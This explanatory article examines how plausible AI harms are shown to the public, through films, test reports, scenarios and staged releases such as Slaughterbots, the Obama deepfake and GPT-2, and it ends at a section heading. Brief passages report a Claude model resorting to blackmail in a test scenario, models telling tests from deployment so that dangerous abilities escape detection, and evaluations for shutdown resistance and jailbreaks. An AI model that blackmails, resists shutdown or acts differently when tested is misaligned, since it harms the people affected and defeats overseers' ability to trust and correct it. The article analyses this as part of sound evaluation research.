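# How plausible near-future harms from advanced AI are shown to the public and to journalists

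## What it means to show a harm before it happens

Since about 2017, people who expect serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence have tried to show it to the public before it happens. They have made short films, staged demonstrations for politicians and reporters, published reports of laboratory tests, and written stories that assign dates to events in the next few years. These harms include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, mass deception, sudden job losses, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Most of the material concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. More and more of it concerns AI agents, which are models that have tools, such as a web browser, and act over many steps with little human input. AI companies, government institutes, campaign groups, academics and journalists all produce such material.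 Some want regulation, some want readers, and AI companies may also want to sell a product.

After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the wreckage, the flight recorder and the list of the dead. A harm that has not occurred leaves no victims, records or footage, so somebody has to construct the evidence. That person must choose which system to use, what situation to put it in, how many times to run it and which run to show. None of this is dishonest in itself, and crash-test laboratories do much the same with a dummy and a wall. But car makers and regulators have had decades to agree on what the dummy represents, whereas *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the testing of advanced AI as a field with virtually no established standards.

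Policymakers who wait for real victims and conclusive data may leave society exposed, but those who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. Constructed evidence is meant to provide some information sooner, though how much it provides depends a good deal on its form.

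### Demonstrations, test reports and scenarios

A demonstration is a staged showing of what an AI system can do or might do, given to persuade or inform an audience. If a real system runs in front of the audience, they learn that this system, set up in this way, did this thing at least once, but not how many rehearsals failed. A film with actors and special effects, like *Slaughterbots* (2017), which is about tiny killer drones, shows actions that no AI system actually performed. Such a film can establish at most that the idea is coherent enough to picture, and engineers would have to judge whether anyone could build the technology.

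A test report describes an experiment on a model, including the task, tools, instructions, number of runs and results. Readers will most often see one in the form of a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and tests. Many of the tests are red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. A good report lets an outsider see what the model did, how often and under what conditions. But the results are evidence about the model under those conditions, and it has become harder to infer from them how it will behave in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real deployment, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

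A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of a possible future, written as a forecast or a thought exercise. *AI 2027*, from 2025, is a well-known example. A scenario involves no experiment or measurement, but it can lay out a chain of causes so that readers can look for the weakest step, and its dates let them eventually compare it with events. Its weakness is that the whole story can be unlikely even when every step looks likely. If a story needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A scenario writer has to pick one of these paths and narrate it as though it were happening, and much of the scenario's force comes from that choice.

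### Capability, propensity and frequency

A model's capability is what it can do when pushed, and its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Similarly, most adults could shoplift but don't. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) use it to divide the testing of dangerous models into two kinds. Their "dangerous capability evaluations" test, for example, whether a model could find and exploit flaws in software. Their "alignment evaluations" test whether it is disposed to use such skills harmfully, and look for behaviour such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that no developer or user supplied.

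Testers have put far more work into measuring AI models' capabilities than their dispositions, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out. The paper adds that some failures come from a model's dispositions, not from a lack of skill. One disposition in its benchmarks is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Among systems of similar ability, differences in such traits led to predictable differences in task performance.

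The distinction matters a great deal when someone has jailbroken a model by bypassing or removing its refusals of harmful requests. If a jailbroken model gives dangerous advice on stage, the audience learns that it can, but has no evidence that the version on sale would give the same advice when asked, or without being asked. The result is still useful where the worry is misuse, because the human brings the intent and the open questions are what the model can do and how easily someone can remove the refusals. Shevlane and colleagues go further and propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it turns out to have aims its makers did not intend.

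An existence proof is evidence that a behaviour can occur, but it doesn't measure how often. One example is the AI company Anthropic's 2025 report that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail inside an invented company. Even a high rate of blackmail over repeated runs would apply only to that scenario, which the testers had written to leave the model few other options. Estimating how often Claude resorts to blackmail in ordinary use would require a sample of that use.

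People who already expected the behaviour tend to focus on the fact that it happened, while others tend to focus on how contrived the demonstration was. Both have a point. A single case is enough to show that the behaviour is possible, and even rare behaviour can affect many people when a system is widely used. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users. A behaviour that affected one in a million of them each week would reach about 700 people a week.

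### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the AI system than with the means already available, such as a web search. It depends on both the person and the alternative. Satellite navigation, for example, gives a tourist in Naples a lot of uplift but gives a taxi driver who grew up there almost none. A demonstration in which a chatbot recites alarming chemistry therefore cannot show uplift, because the audience doesn't know what the same person would have found in an afternoon at a library.

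Measuring uplift requires a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. If volunteers chose for themselves, the results might differ because more motivated or more skilled people opted for the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that even a randomised trial can go wrong if people in the comparison group quietly use a chatbot anyway, or if the developer updates the model halfway through. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards give separate scores for people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI, along with the statistical uncertainty. Readers could then see how much the combination added.

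Even specialists use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines* finds that RAND, an American research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's testing institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means improvement from one version of a model to the next. Readers can also mistake a precaution for proof of danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models, but a newspaper reader may come away thinking the companies had proved that the models give such help, which they did not claim.

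### What fear does to an audience

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat. Health campaigners had used and studied such messages for decades, on subjects such as smoking and drink-driving, before anyone made films about AI. According to Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, the theory researchers now use most often is the extended parallel process model. The communication scholar Kim Witte published it in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Earlier theories could explain the many studies in which more fear produced more persuasion, but not those in which the message had the opposite of its intended effect.

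*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how people respond to a warning. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there and the message has no effect. If it seems both serious and likely, they become afraid, and the fear leads them to judge efficacy, which means whether something effective can be done about the threat and whether they can help do it. A person who believes both tries to reduce the danger. In Witte's example, she accepts that she is at risk of skin cancer and resolves to wear sunscreen. Someone just as frightened who thinks it is too late for sunscreen tries to reduce her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk, or deciding that the campaigners are manipulating her.

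The level of threat determines how strongly people respond, and their sense of efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or only manage their fear. When people have a middling sense of efficacy, increasingly scary messages at first lead them to do more about the danger. At what Witte calls the critical point, the threat exceeds their confidence that they can cope with it, and they give up on the danger and start managing their fear. Beyond that point, scarier messages are less effective. People with high efficacy never reach the critical point, while people with very low efficacy are past it almost from the start.

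Witte notes that communicators often leave out the efficacy half. After Chernobyl, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear power stations found that only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened, and 43% asked about prevention and the consequences of exposure.

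Advanced AI does not fit Witte's model neatly. She places reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology among the hazards where people feel great threat and little efficacy. An AI catastrophe seems to belong there too, since individuals have no protection against it comparable to sunscreen. Someone who has just watched a frightening film about AI can sign a petition or write to a legislator, but may reasonably doubt that either does much, in which case the model predicts denial or resentment. However, Witte developed the model largely around risks that individuals can reduce themselves, and she classes angry protest by a reactor's neighbours as a way of coping with fear. For a hazard that only governments and companies can reduce, protest may be the closest thing people have to a protective action. Experiments are needed to show how audiences respond.

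### Criti-hype and information hazards

A warning can also help the technology it warns about. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in 2021 for criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology and so promotes it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American regulation of AI products that cannot work as advertised, gives an example. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Scientific evidence suggests that software cannot read emotions this way. A ban based on his worry might stop the police from using the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. It would also lend official support to the makers' claim that the software works.

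A warning about AI is criti-hype only if its claims are inflated. If a model can do what the warning describes, the warning is accurate, even if the company welcomes the publicity. Applying the term therefore requires checking what the model can do, a step that people who use it sometimes skip.

Accurate warnings can themselves add to the danger. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example, but less detailed information can also be hazardous. Bostrom argues that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, sometimes makes others more likely to try to replicate it. Discussing an idea that is already public can also increase the risk, because an adversary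 has countless avenues to search and can learn from the discussion which ones are promising. Clumsy secrecy has the same effect, because the adversary can infer from it that the secret is worth having.

The details a sceptic would need to check the result of a demonstration would often also let a criminal repeat it. If developers withhold the questions they used in a test on biological weapons, they protect the public but give it little evidence beyond their own account of the results.

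### The dispute over staged evidence

Defenders of demonstrations argue that people respond poorly to dangers they cannot see. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 two American government health authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, the problem was fairly easy to fix, and no industry stood to lose. The public still did very little because, Witte says, people did not feel threatened. Legislators may be no quicker to act. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* cites research suggesting that policymakers come to support regulation after several high-profile failures or harms to individual liberty, and seldom because of ethical arguments alone. Defenders say that if the first high-profile failure of an advanced AI system could be very large, some artifice is justified to show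 people a convincing imitation beforehand.

Critics reply that the artifice is the problem. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that overestimating what AI can do can lead to harmful products, narrower research and misguided policy. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the page for a 2023 podcast with Vinsel, describes talk of ruinous technology as what people tell you "when they're selling something". NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a commentary on a later essay by Vinsel, relays his complaint that critics of technology focus on the latest hyped invention rather than the ones already hurting people. By that standard, the AI-assisted scams, fraud and non-consensual intimate images that Bengio and colleagues document, which can be shown without staging, deserve more of the public's attention than any staged catastrophe.

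Defenders and critics can both be right about different demonstrations. Both can accept a careful test and reject a misleading film. Judging a particular demonstration requires asking routine questions about it.

- What was real? A working model may have produced the behaviour, or a scriptwriter may have.
- What did the makers arrange? They may have removed the model's refusals, written the situation it faced, given it unusual tools, or picked the best run out of many.
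- Who checked it? Shevlane and colleagues distinguish testing by the developer, by outside researchers with access to the model, and by independent auditors. They see no substitute for the developer's own knowledge of its model, but the developer also has the most at stake in the result. In 2023 they described the supply of auditors as under-developed.
- Who saw it, and in what version? A legislator at a private briefing, a reader of the full system card and someone who saw only the headline may have received three different messages.
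- What followed? There may have been a law, a delayed release, a burst of publicity or nothing at all, and whatever came afterwards may have had other causes.

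## Two short films: Slaughterbots (2017) and the fake Obama video (2018)

Two short videos, *Slaughterbots* (2017) and a fake video of Barack Obama (2018), warned the public about things AI would soon make possible. *Slaughterbots* is a drama about a weapon that did not exist, and its critics argued about whether its events could ever happen. The other video shows Obama saying things he never said. Its makers used software that people could already download. Because the video was itself a fake, researchers could show it to viewers and measure their reactions.

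### How Slaughterbots came about

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had spent several years campaigning for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, find and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2015 he addressed diplomats in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN agreement through which governments discuss such arms. That summer 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban. Russell (2022) recalls that the campaign's supporters realised they needed more than PowerPoint presentations.

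Russell had also found that officials misunderstood his concern, which was that one person could launch as many autonomous weapons as he could buy, because they need no operator. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described a senior Defense Department official who assured him in all seriousness that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films.

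Stuart Russell wrote a one-page outline for *Slaughterbots*. A production company, Space Digital, turned it into a script that kept little of the outline, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, paid for the film. It runs for just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone on stage, and it uses face recognition to kill a mannequin. He then offers $25 million worth of the drones, enough to kill half a city. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* quotes his next line, "The bad half." Soon unknown attackers are using the drones to kill student activists and senators from one party. In the last forty seconds Russell appears as himself, explains that the film combines and miniaturises existing technologies, and asks viewers to help stop it. By the standards of Witte's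 work on fear appeals, the film contains a lot of threat and very little about what viewers could do.

All the drones in *Slaughterbots* are computer-generated, including the one in the salesman's hand. Callender (2017), complaining of a "multimedia shock campaign" in *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided*, pointed out that the makers also put up a website for the invented company. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. Russell takes their mistake as a sign of how far the technology had come by 2017, and he may be right. But it also suggests that people in the field could watch the film without knowing which parts were invented, and the general public probably did no better.

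The Institute released the film on 12 November 2017, the day before government experts began a week of talks in Geneva. ICT4Peace reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinates, screened it at a side event there. The Russian ambassador asked Russell, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

The talks ended with an agreement to continue them. Russell called this a small victory, since the CCW acts only by consensus, and he put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even. By 2022, 30 countries had declared support for a treaty, but he described the effort as at a standstill, with the American and Russian governments arguing that a ban was unnecessary. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, reports that the film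 had more than 70 million views across several platforms by the end of 2018. Picture editors also began to illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with stills from the film instead of Terminators, which was one of Russell's aims. There is no sign that the film persuaded the governments whose consent the treaty needed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021) announced a second film. This time the Institute added a long interview about the ideas behind the film and a panel discussion that included the International Committee of the Red Cross, so curious viewers could learn more.

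### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped draw up the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, published the best-known rebuttal in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. Its opening, which his think tank reprinted as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calls the film great propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument. Scharre did not dispute that engineers could build the drone. He disputed nearly everything that happens after they build it. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected as questionable at best and fanciful at worst:

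- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody has an effective defence against them;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He also thought a ban would do little good. Russell and three colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in the same magazine in January 2018. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces long extracts.

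The film's scenario depends on all four assumptions. If any one of them fails, drones may still be used for assassinations, but they will not massacre half a city.

### Could anyone build it, and would anyone build millions?

Russell and Scharre held similar views on the feasibility of a single drone. Russell told Crowder that within a few months a good team could build a harmless version that would fly into a building, find a particular person and hand them a rose. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the weapon in under two years. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also runs a small drone company, agreed in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017) that the threat was real.

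In April 2018 a Swiss government centre tested a small explosive charge on a model of a human head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. Describing this test to a reporter for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said the Swiss had "made some to see if they would work". The test shows only that the explosion would kill, not whether a tiny drone could find and reach its victim.

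They disagreed mainly about the step from one drone to mass killing. Russell and his co-authors argue that it follows logically. If a weapon needs no human supervisor, a few people can launch any number, so it is potentially a weapon of mass destruction. This is correct, but it removes only one limit, the supply of operators. Someone still has to manufacture the drones, move them near the target and get them past any obstacles.

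Cost is not much of an obstacle. Weaver estimated that, after spending $10 million on design, he could make such drones for about $200 each. At that price, the salesman's $25 million would buy 125,000 of them. If each drone killed one person, they would kill half the population of a city of 250,000, so the salesman's boast is roughly consistent with Weaver's estimate. The weak part is the assumption that every drone would kill someone.

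The reply cites two examples as evidence that governments were already heading towards mass production: the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, and a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 tiny Perdix drones that coordinated their own movements. Neither is a slaughterbot, because the Switchblade needs a radio link to a human, as the co-authors concede, and the Perdix drones carried no weapons. The co-authors expected an arms race to produce drones that combined the Switchblade's ability to kill with the Perdix drones' autonomy.

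Longreads describes Replicator, an American programme to field thousands of small, cheap, uncrewed vehicles by August 2025, and reports that drones in Ukraine can target people autonomously, though a human was still directing them. So Russell and his colleagues were right that militaries would want small drones in great numbers. But buying them for the battlefield is different from stockpiling them to wipe out a population, which Scharre had called implausible.

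Russell's strongest example of autonomy in use is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone about the size of a dinner plate. He cites a 2021 UN report that fighters retreating in Libya in 2020 were "hunted down and remotely engaged". He puts the word "autonomously" before that phrase, outside the quotation marks, and the phrase itself does not establish whether a person chose the targets. The Kargu does make the ambassador's estimate of 25 to 30 years look far too long, but it is much larger than the palm-sized drones that kill people in the film.

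### Are there defences?

Scharre was most scornful about the film's claim that nobody can defend themselves. Governments were already working on ways to jam, shoot down, hack and net small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He suggested layered defences against the larger drones, which blast a hole in a wall in one scene to let the others through.

Asked about the salesman's claim that his product is unstoppable, Russell replied, "of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" But he too knew of no effective countermeasure. He and his co-authors compared the situation to the Blitz, when the British had every reason to stop the German bombers. After nine months and 40,000 sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, by the co-authors' figures. This is a single case, chosen because it supports their argument, and a bomber at night in 1941 is a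 very different target from a toy-sized quadcopter. It does show that people can badly need a defence and still not get one quickly, which answers Scharre's argument that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in defences.

The American military was funding research on protecting convoys from drone swarms, but Weaver argued that police cannot fire lasers or bullets over a shopping street and that no city will pay a million dollars for each system. Chicken wire may well protect a window, but it is not much use to someone walking to work.

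The war in Ukraine has since provided plenty of evidence, which partly supports both positions. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a Ukrainian prototype that stretches razor wire between a motor and a spinning anchor to cut the optical fibres that some Russian drones trail behind them. The device is low-tech, like chicken wire, and the newsletter doubts that it is practical. Designers adopted the fibres because jamming had worked against radio-controlled drones, and others got round jamming by making drones more autonomous. The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* credits the autonomous features of Russia's Orlan-10 with evading Ukrainian countermeasures, and quotes an expert who expects neither attackers nor defenders to gain a lasting advantage. Scharre was right that countermeasures exist, and the film was wrong to present its drones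 as unstoppable. But countermeasures also fail, sometimes for months, and a surprise attack on civilians could succeed if they failed just once.

### Would terrorists get them, and would a treaty help?

Scharre distinguished two threats that the film treats as one. Terrorists can already turn a hobby drone into a crude weapon, and he thought nothing could prevent it, just as nothing prevents them from driving cars into crowds. But he thought it would be harder for them to obtain and coordinate thousands of military drones. In reply, the co-authors argued that mass production would remove this difficulty. Islamic State had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, which they thought was probably enough to buy millions of such weapons if the black market offered them. Whether it would offer them depends on whether the weapons would be mass-produced, which is disputed.

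So far the evidence favors Scharre on this point. Islamic State made more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, and in January 2018 thirteen home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Kallenborn does not count the Syrian raid as a swarm, because nothing indicates that the drones communicated with each other, and in May 2020 he knew of no attack by a true swarm anywhere. The Cipher Brief later reported that experts were baffled that terrorists had still not carried out the kind of drone attack the experts feared. Such an attack could still happen, but it hasn't in nine years, whereas the film shows killers getting slaughterbots almost at once.

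Kallenborn nevertheless agrees with Russell on the term "weapons of mass destruction". He argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms would qualify, partly because they could kill on a large scale and partly because they could not reliably tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle. The second reason fits the film poorly, because its drones are frightening for picking out exactly the people their owner wants dead. Scharre had earlier wondered whether a ban would even cover the weapons in the film, since they are fairly discriminating.

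On the problem terrorists pose for a treaty, Russell argued that someone with a few dozen drones may as well pilot them by hand. Only an attack with tens of thousands would require autonomy, and making that many would require a factory, which inspectors could find. He pointed out that nobody mass-produces chemical weapons since the convention against them, even though recipes are easy to find. Weaver, who was at least as frightened as Russell, thought autonomous weapons were inevitable and wanted the money spent on cheap civilian defences. In 2019 a group of advocates and opponents met at Tegmark's house and considered a compromise that would ban only weapons below a certain size. It would have prohibited the film's drones but let the great powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Neither kind of treaty is in force, so later events can't test Scharre's claim that a ban would be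 futile.

### The fake Obama video

In April 2018 the online publisher BuzzFeed released a deepfake of Obama. A deepfake is a video in which software has altered or generated a person's face or voice so that they seem to do or say something they did not. In this one, Obama appears to speak to the camera from an office. He warns that enemies can now make anyone seem to say anything and then, as if to demonstrate, crudely insults Donald Trump. About halfway through, the screen splits to show the comedian and film director Jordan Peele speaking the same words in the same voice.

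Jordan Peele supplied the voice by impersonating Obama, so only the face was faked with software. BuzzFeed's producers fitted Peele's mouth onto existing footage of Obama with ordinary editing software, then refined the result with FakeApp, a free face-swapping program, which took more than fifty hours of processing. The video showed that a professional team with a gifted mimic could make a passable fake president in 2018, but not that anybody could do so in an afternoon.

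Peele and BuzzFeed revealed that the video was fake because they meant it as a public service announcement. They wanted viewers to be more careful about what they trusted online and to rely on established news sources, and viewers who never learned of the forgery would have missed the lesson. Viewers could see the original and the forgery side by side, while viewers of *Slaughterbots* had to take Russell's word that the weapon was feasible. Neither Peele nor BuzzFeed could know how many people such a fake would fool without the reveal.

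Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested whether the fake Obama video deceived viewers in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020). They showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions: the full video, a 26-second cut without the reveal, or a four-second clip containing little more than the insult. Then they asked whether Obama had said it. About 16% believed he had, 33% did not know, and 51% gave the right answer. Cutting the reveal did not noticeably increase the share who were deceived, but it did increase the share who were uncertain, from about 28% for the full video to between 35% and 37% for the two cuts.

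Participants who were uncertain also had less trust in news on social media, and Vaccari and Chadwick conclude that deepfakes may do more harm by confusing people than by convincing them. Participants were randomly assigned to different cuts of the video, which gives strong evidence that the cuts affected uncertainty. The evidence that uncertainty reduced trust is weaker, because the researchers couldn't assign people to be uncertain, and people who doubt one clip may be more distrustful to begin with. The insult was also an unlikely thing for a former president known for his restraint to say on camera, so a duller, more believable lie might have fooled more people.

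More than a quarter of those who watched Peele unmask himself were still unsure. The reveal at least concerned a particular video, whereas a general warning that deepfakes exist doesn't help viewers decide which videos to doubt. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, reports two survey experiments in which some participants received such a warning before watching political videos. The warned participants were no better at spotting fakes, but they were more inclined to call whatever they saw fake, including genuine footage. A politician caught on camera could exploit this distrust by claiming that the recording is a deepfake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron have called the "liar's dividend". Most of what Peele's Obama says is a general warning of this kind, and the more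 widely people heard it, the easier such a denial would be to believe.

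## Models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 (2019) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026)

Ten months after BuzzFeed released its fake Obama video, OpenAI raised the same worry about written text. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research institute, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to deceive others on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both put their names to the GPT-2 announcement, later helped to found Anthropic, which Amodei runs.

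Each developer warned about a working model, which is better evidence than a film with computer-generated drones. But withholding the model also removed the easiest way to check the warning, and critics called both announcements advertising.

### What OpenAI announced

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included samples, which the company acknowledged picking by hand. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the model's attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes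 wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It therefore published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an "experiment", wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped that holding the model back would give people time to discuss the consequences. It also told the public to become more sceptical of text online, just as deepfakes had already made people more sceptical of images.

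### What journalists got and what they printed

The Next Web reports that OpenAI emailed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Some of them tried the model. According to Futurism, Wired entered "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got the sort of conspiracy theory found on disreputable political websites. BetaNews' *Fake news* describes how the Guardian entered the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and got a plausible continuation.

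Letting reporters choose the prompts was better than just showing them the hand-picked samples, but a few prompts could show only that the model was able to write political nonsense. OpenAI was worried about scale, and a reporter could not find out in an afternoon whether thousands of such articles would be cheap to produce or whether readers would believe them. Clark told MIT Technology Review only that the team had found it "possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily".

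The headlines were much less cautious than OpenAI's announcement, which did not call the model too dangerous to release. The Independent ran *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), Wired ran "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and Gizmodo's headline attributed the same claim to an "Elon Musk-backed AI Company". The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* quotes Clark as "not sounding the alarm" yet, although he thought two or three more years of progress might change that. Readers got the impression that OpenAI had found harm, when it had only been unable to rule harm out. Companies that released models with extra biological safeguards in 2025 faced the same misunderstanding.

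The Next Web blamed both OpenAI and reporters for the confusion. OpenAI's email was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and OpenAI's representatives later explained that they were mostly concerned about the general issue. Reporters conflated the two. Most of the articles were quite thorough, but people who saw only the headline would have thought that a laboratory had locked up a dangerous machine. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called the headline "overwrought".

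### The researchers' objections

Many researchers were annoyed. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. He did not address OpenAI's fear, which was that software could spread it without the salary and sleep a human propagandist needs.

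In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, grouped academics' complaints into two kinds. One was that GPT-2 was nothing special, and the other was that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of an existing system, but he thought this missed the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was astonished. He had been warning about misuse for a while, but few people outside the field had paid attention until OpenAI showed them what a model could do.

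Howard also estimated what it would take to copy the model. Renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. A team could instead buy eight processors and do it in ten months for around $20,000. So he expected the decision to delay others by at least a couple of months and keep the technology from anyone who couldn't spend about $100,000. But the foreign governments he feared most, those running disinformation campaigns, could easily afford that, while many people who might build defences could not.

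Howard still saw a case for delay. Computer security researchers who find a flaw are expected to warn those affected and give them time to prepare before publishing the details. He did not want zero-days, which are attacks through flaws the defenders don't yet know about, to become normal in AI. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

Howard argued that the hard part of a technology is usually showing that something can be done, and Bostrom makes the same point about information hazards. If they are right, OpenAI gave away much of the important information the day it announced GPT-2. It had to show what the model could do to persuade people of the danger, and groups able to copy the model could see this too.

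### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a "staged release", in which a developer that fears misuse publishes a model in steps or to selected users first. OpenAI published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 and studied the effects between releases. It released the last version on 5 November (Synced, 2019). The table gives each version's size and the credibility scores people gave its text in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

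| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | no score published |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The survey was one of several outside research projects on GPT-2. By August OpenAI had given the unreleased full model to four research organisations, including Cornell and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. An earlier Cornell study found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing models.

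In November OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from the new scores. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the version already available, so the company reasoned that releasing it would add little risk. That reasoning is sensible within limits, but a developer that always compares a model with its own previous release can reach almost any score in small steps. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version published in May. The scores are also weak evidence of how much political damage such articles could do, because readers can find an article credible without changing their minds.

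The Middlebury researchers tested misuse more directly by fine-tuning GPT-2, or training it further on a narrow set of texts, to generate propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. The result shows that an extremist group could use the model, but not that any group would find it more useful than its existing writers.

GPT-2's output turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human-written posts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

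OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases. It also conceded that it couldn't know of every threat, and spammers have no reason to disclose which software they use. The public had never had the full model when OpenAI wrote this, so no one could have learned from those nine months what people would do with it.

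The delay lasted longer than Howard's minimum of a couple of months, mostly because others chose to cooperate. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Several, including the company Hugging Face, had adopted a policy similar to OpenAI's.

### What people now cite GPT-2 to prove

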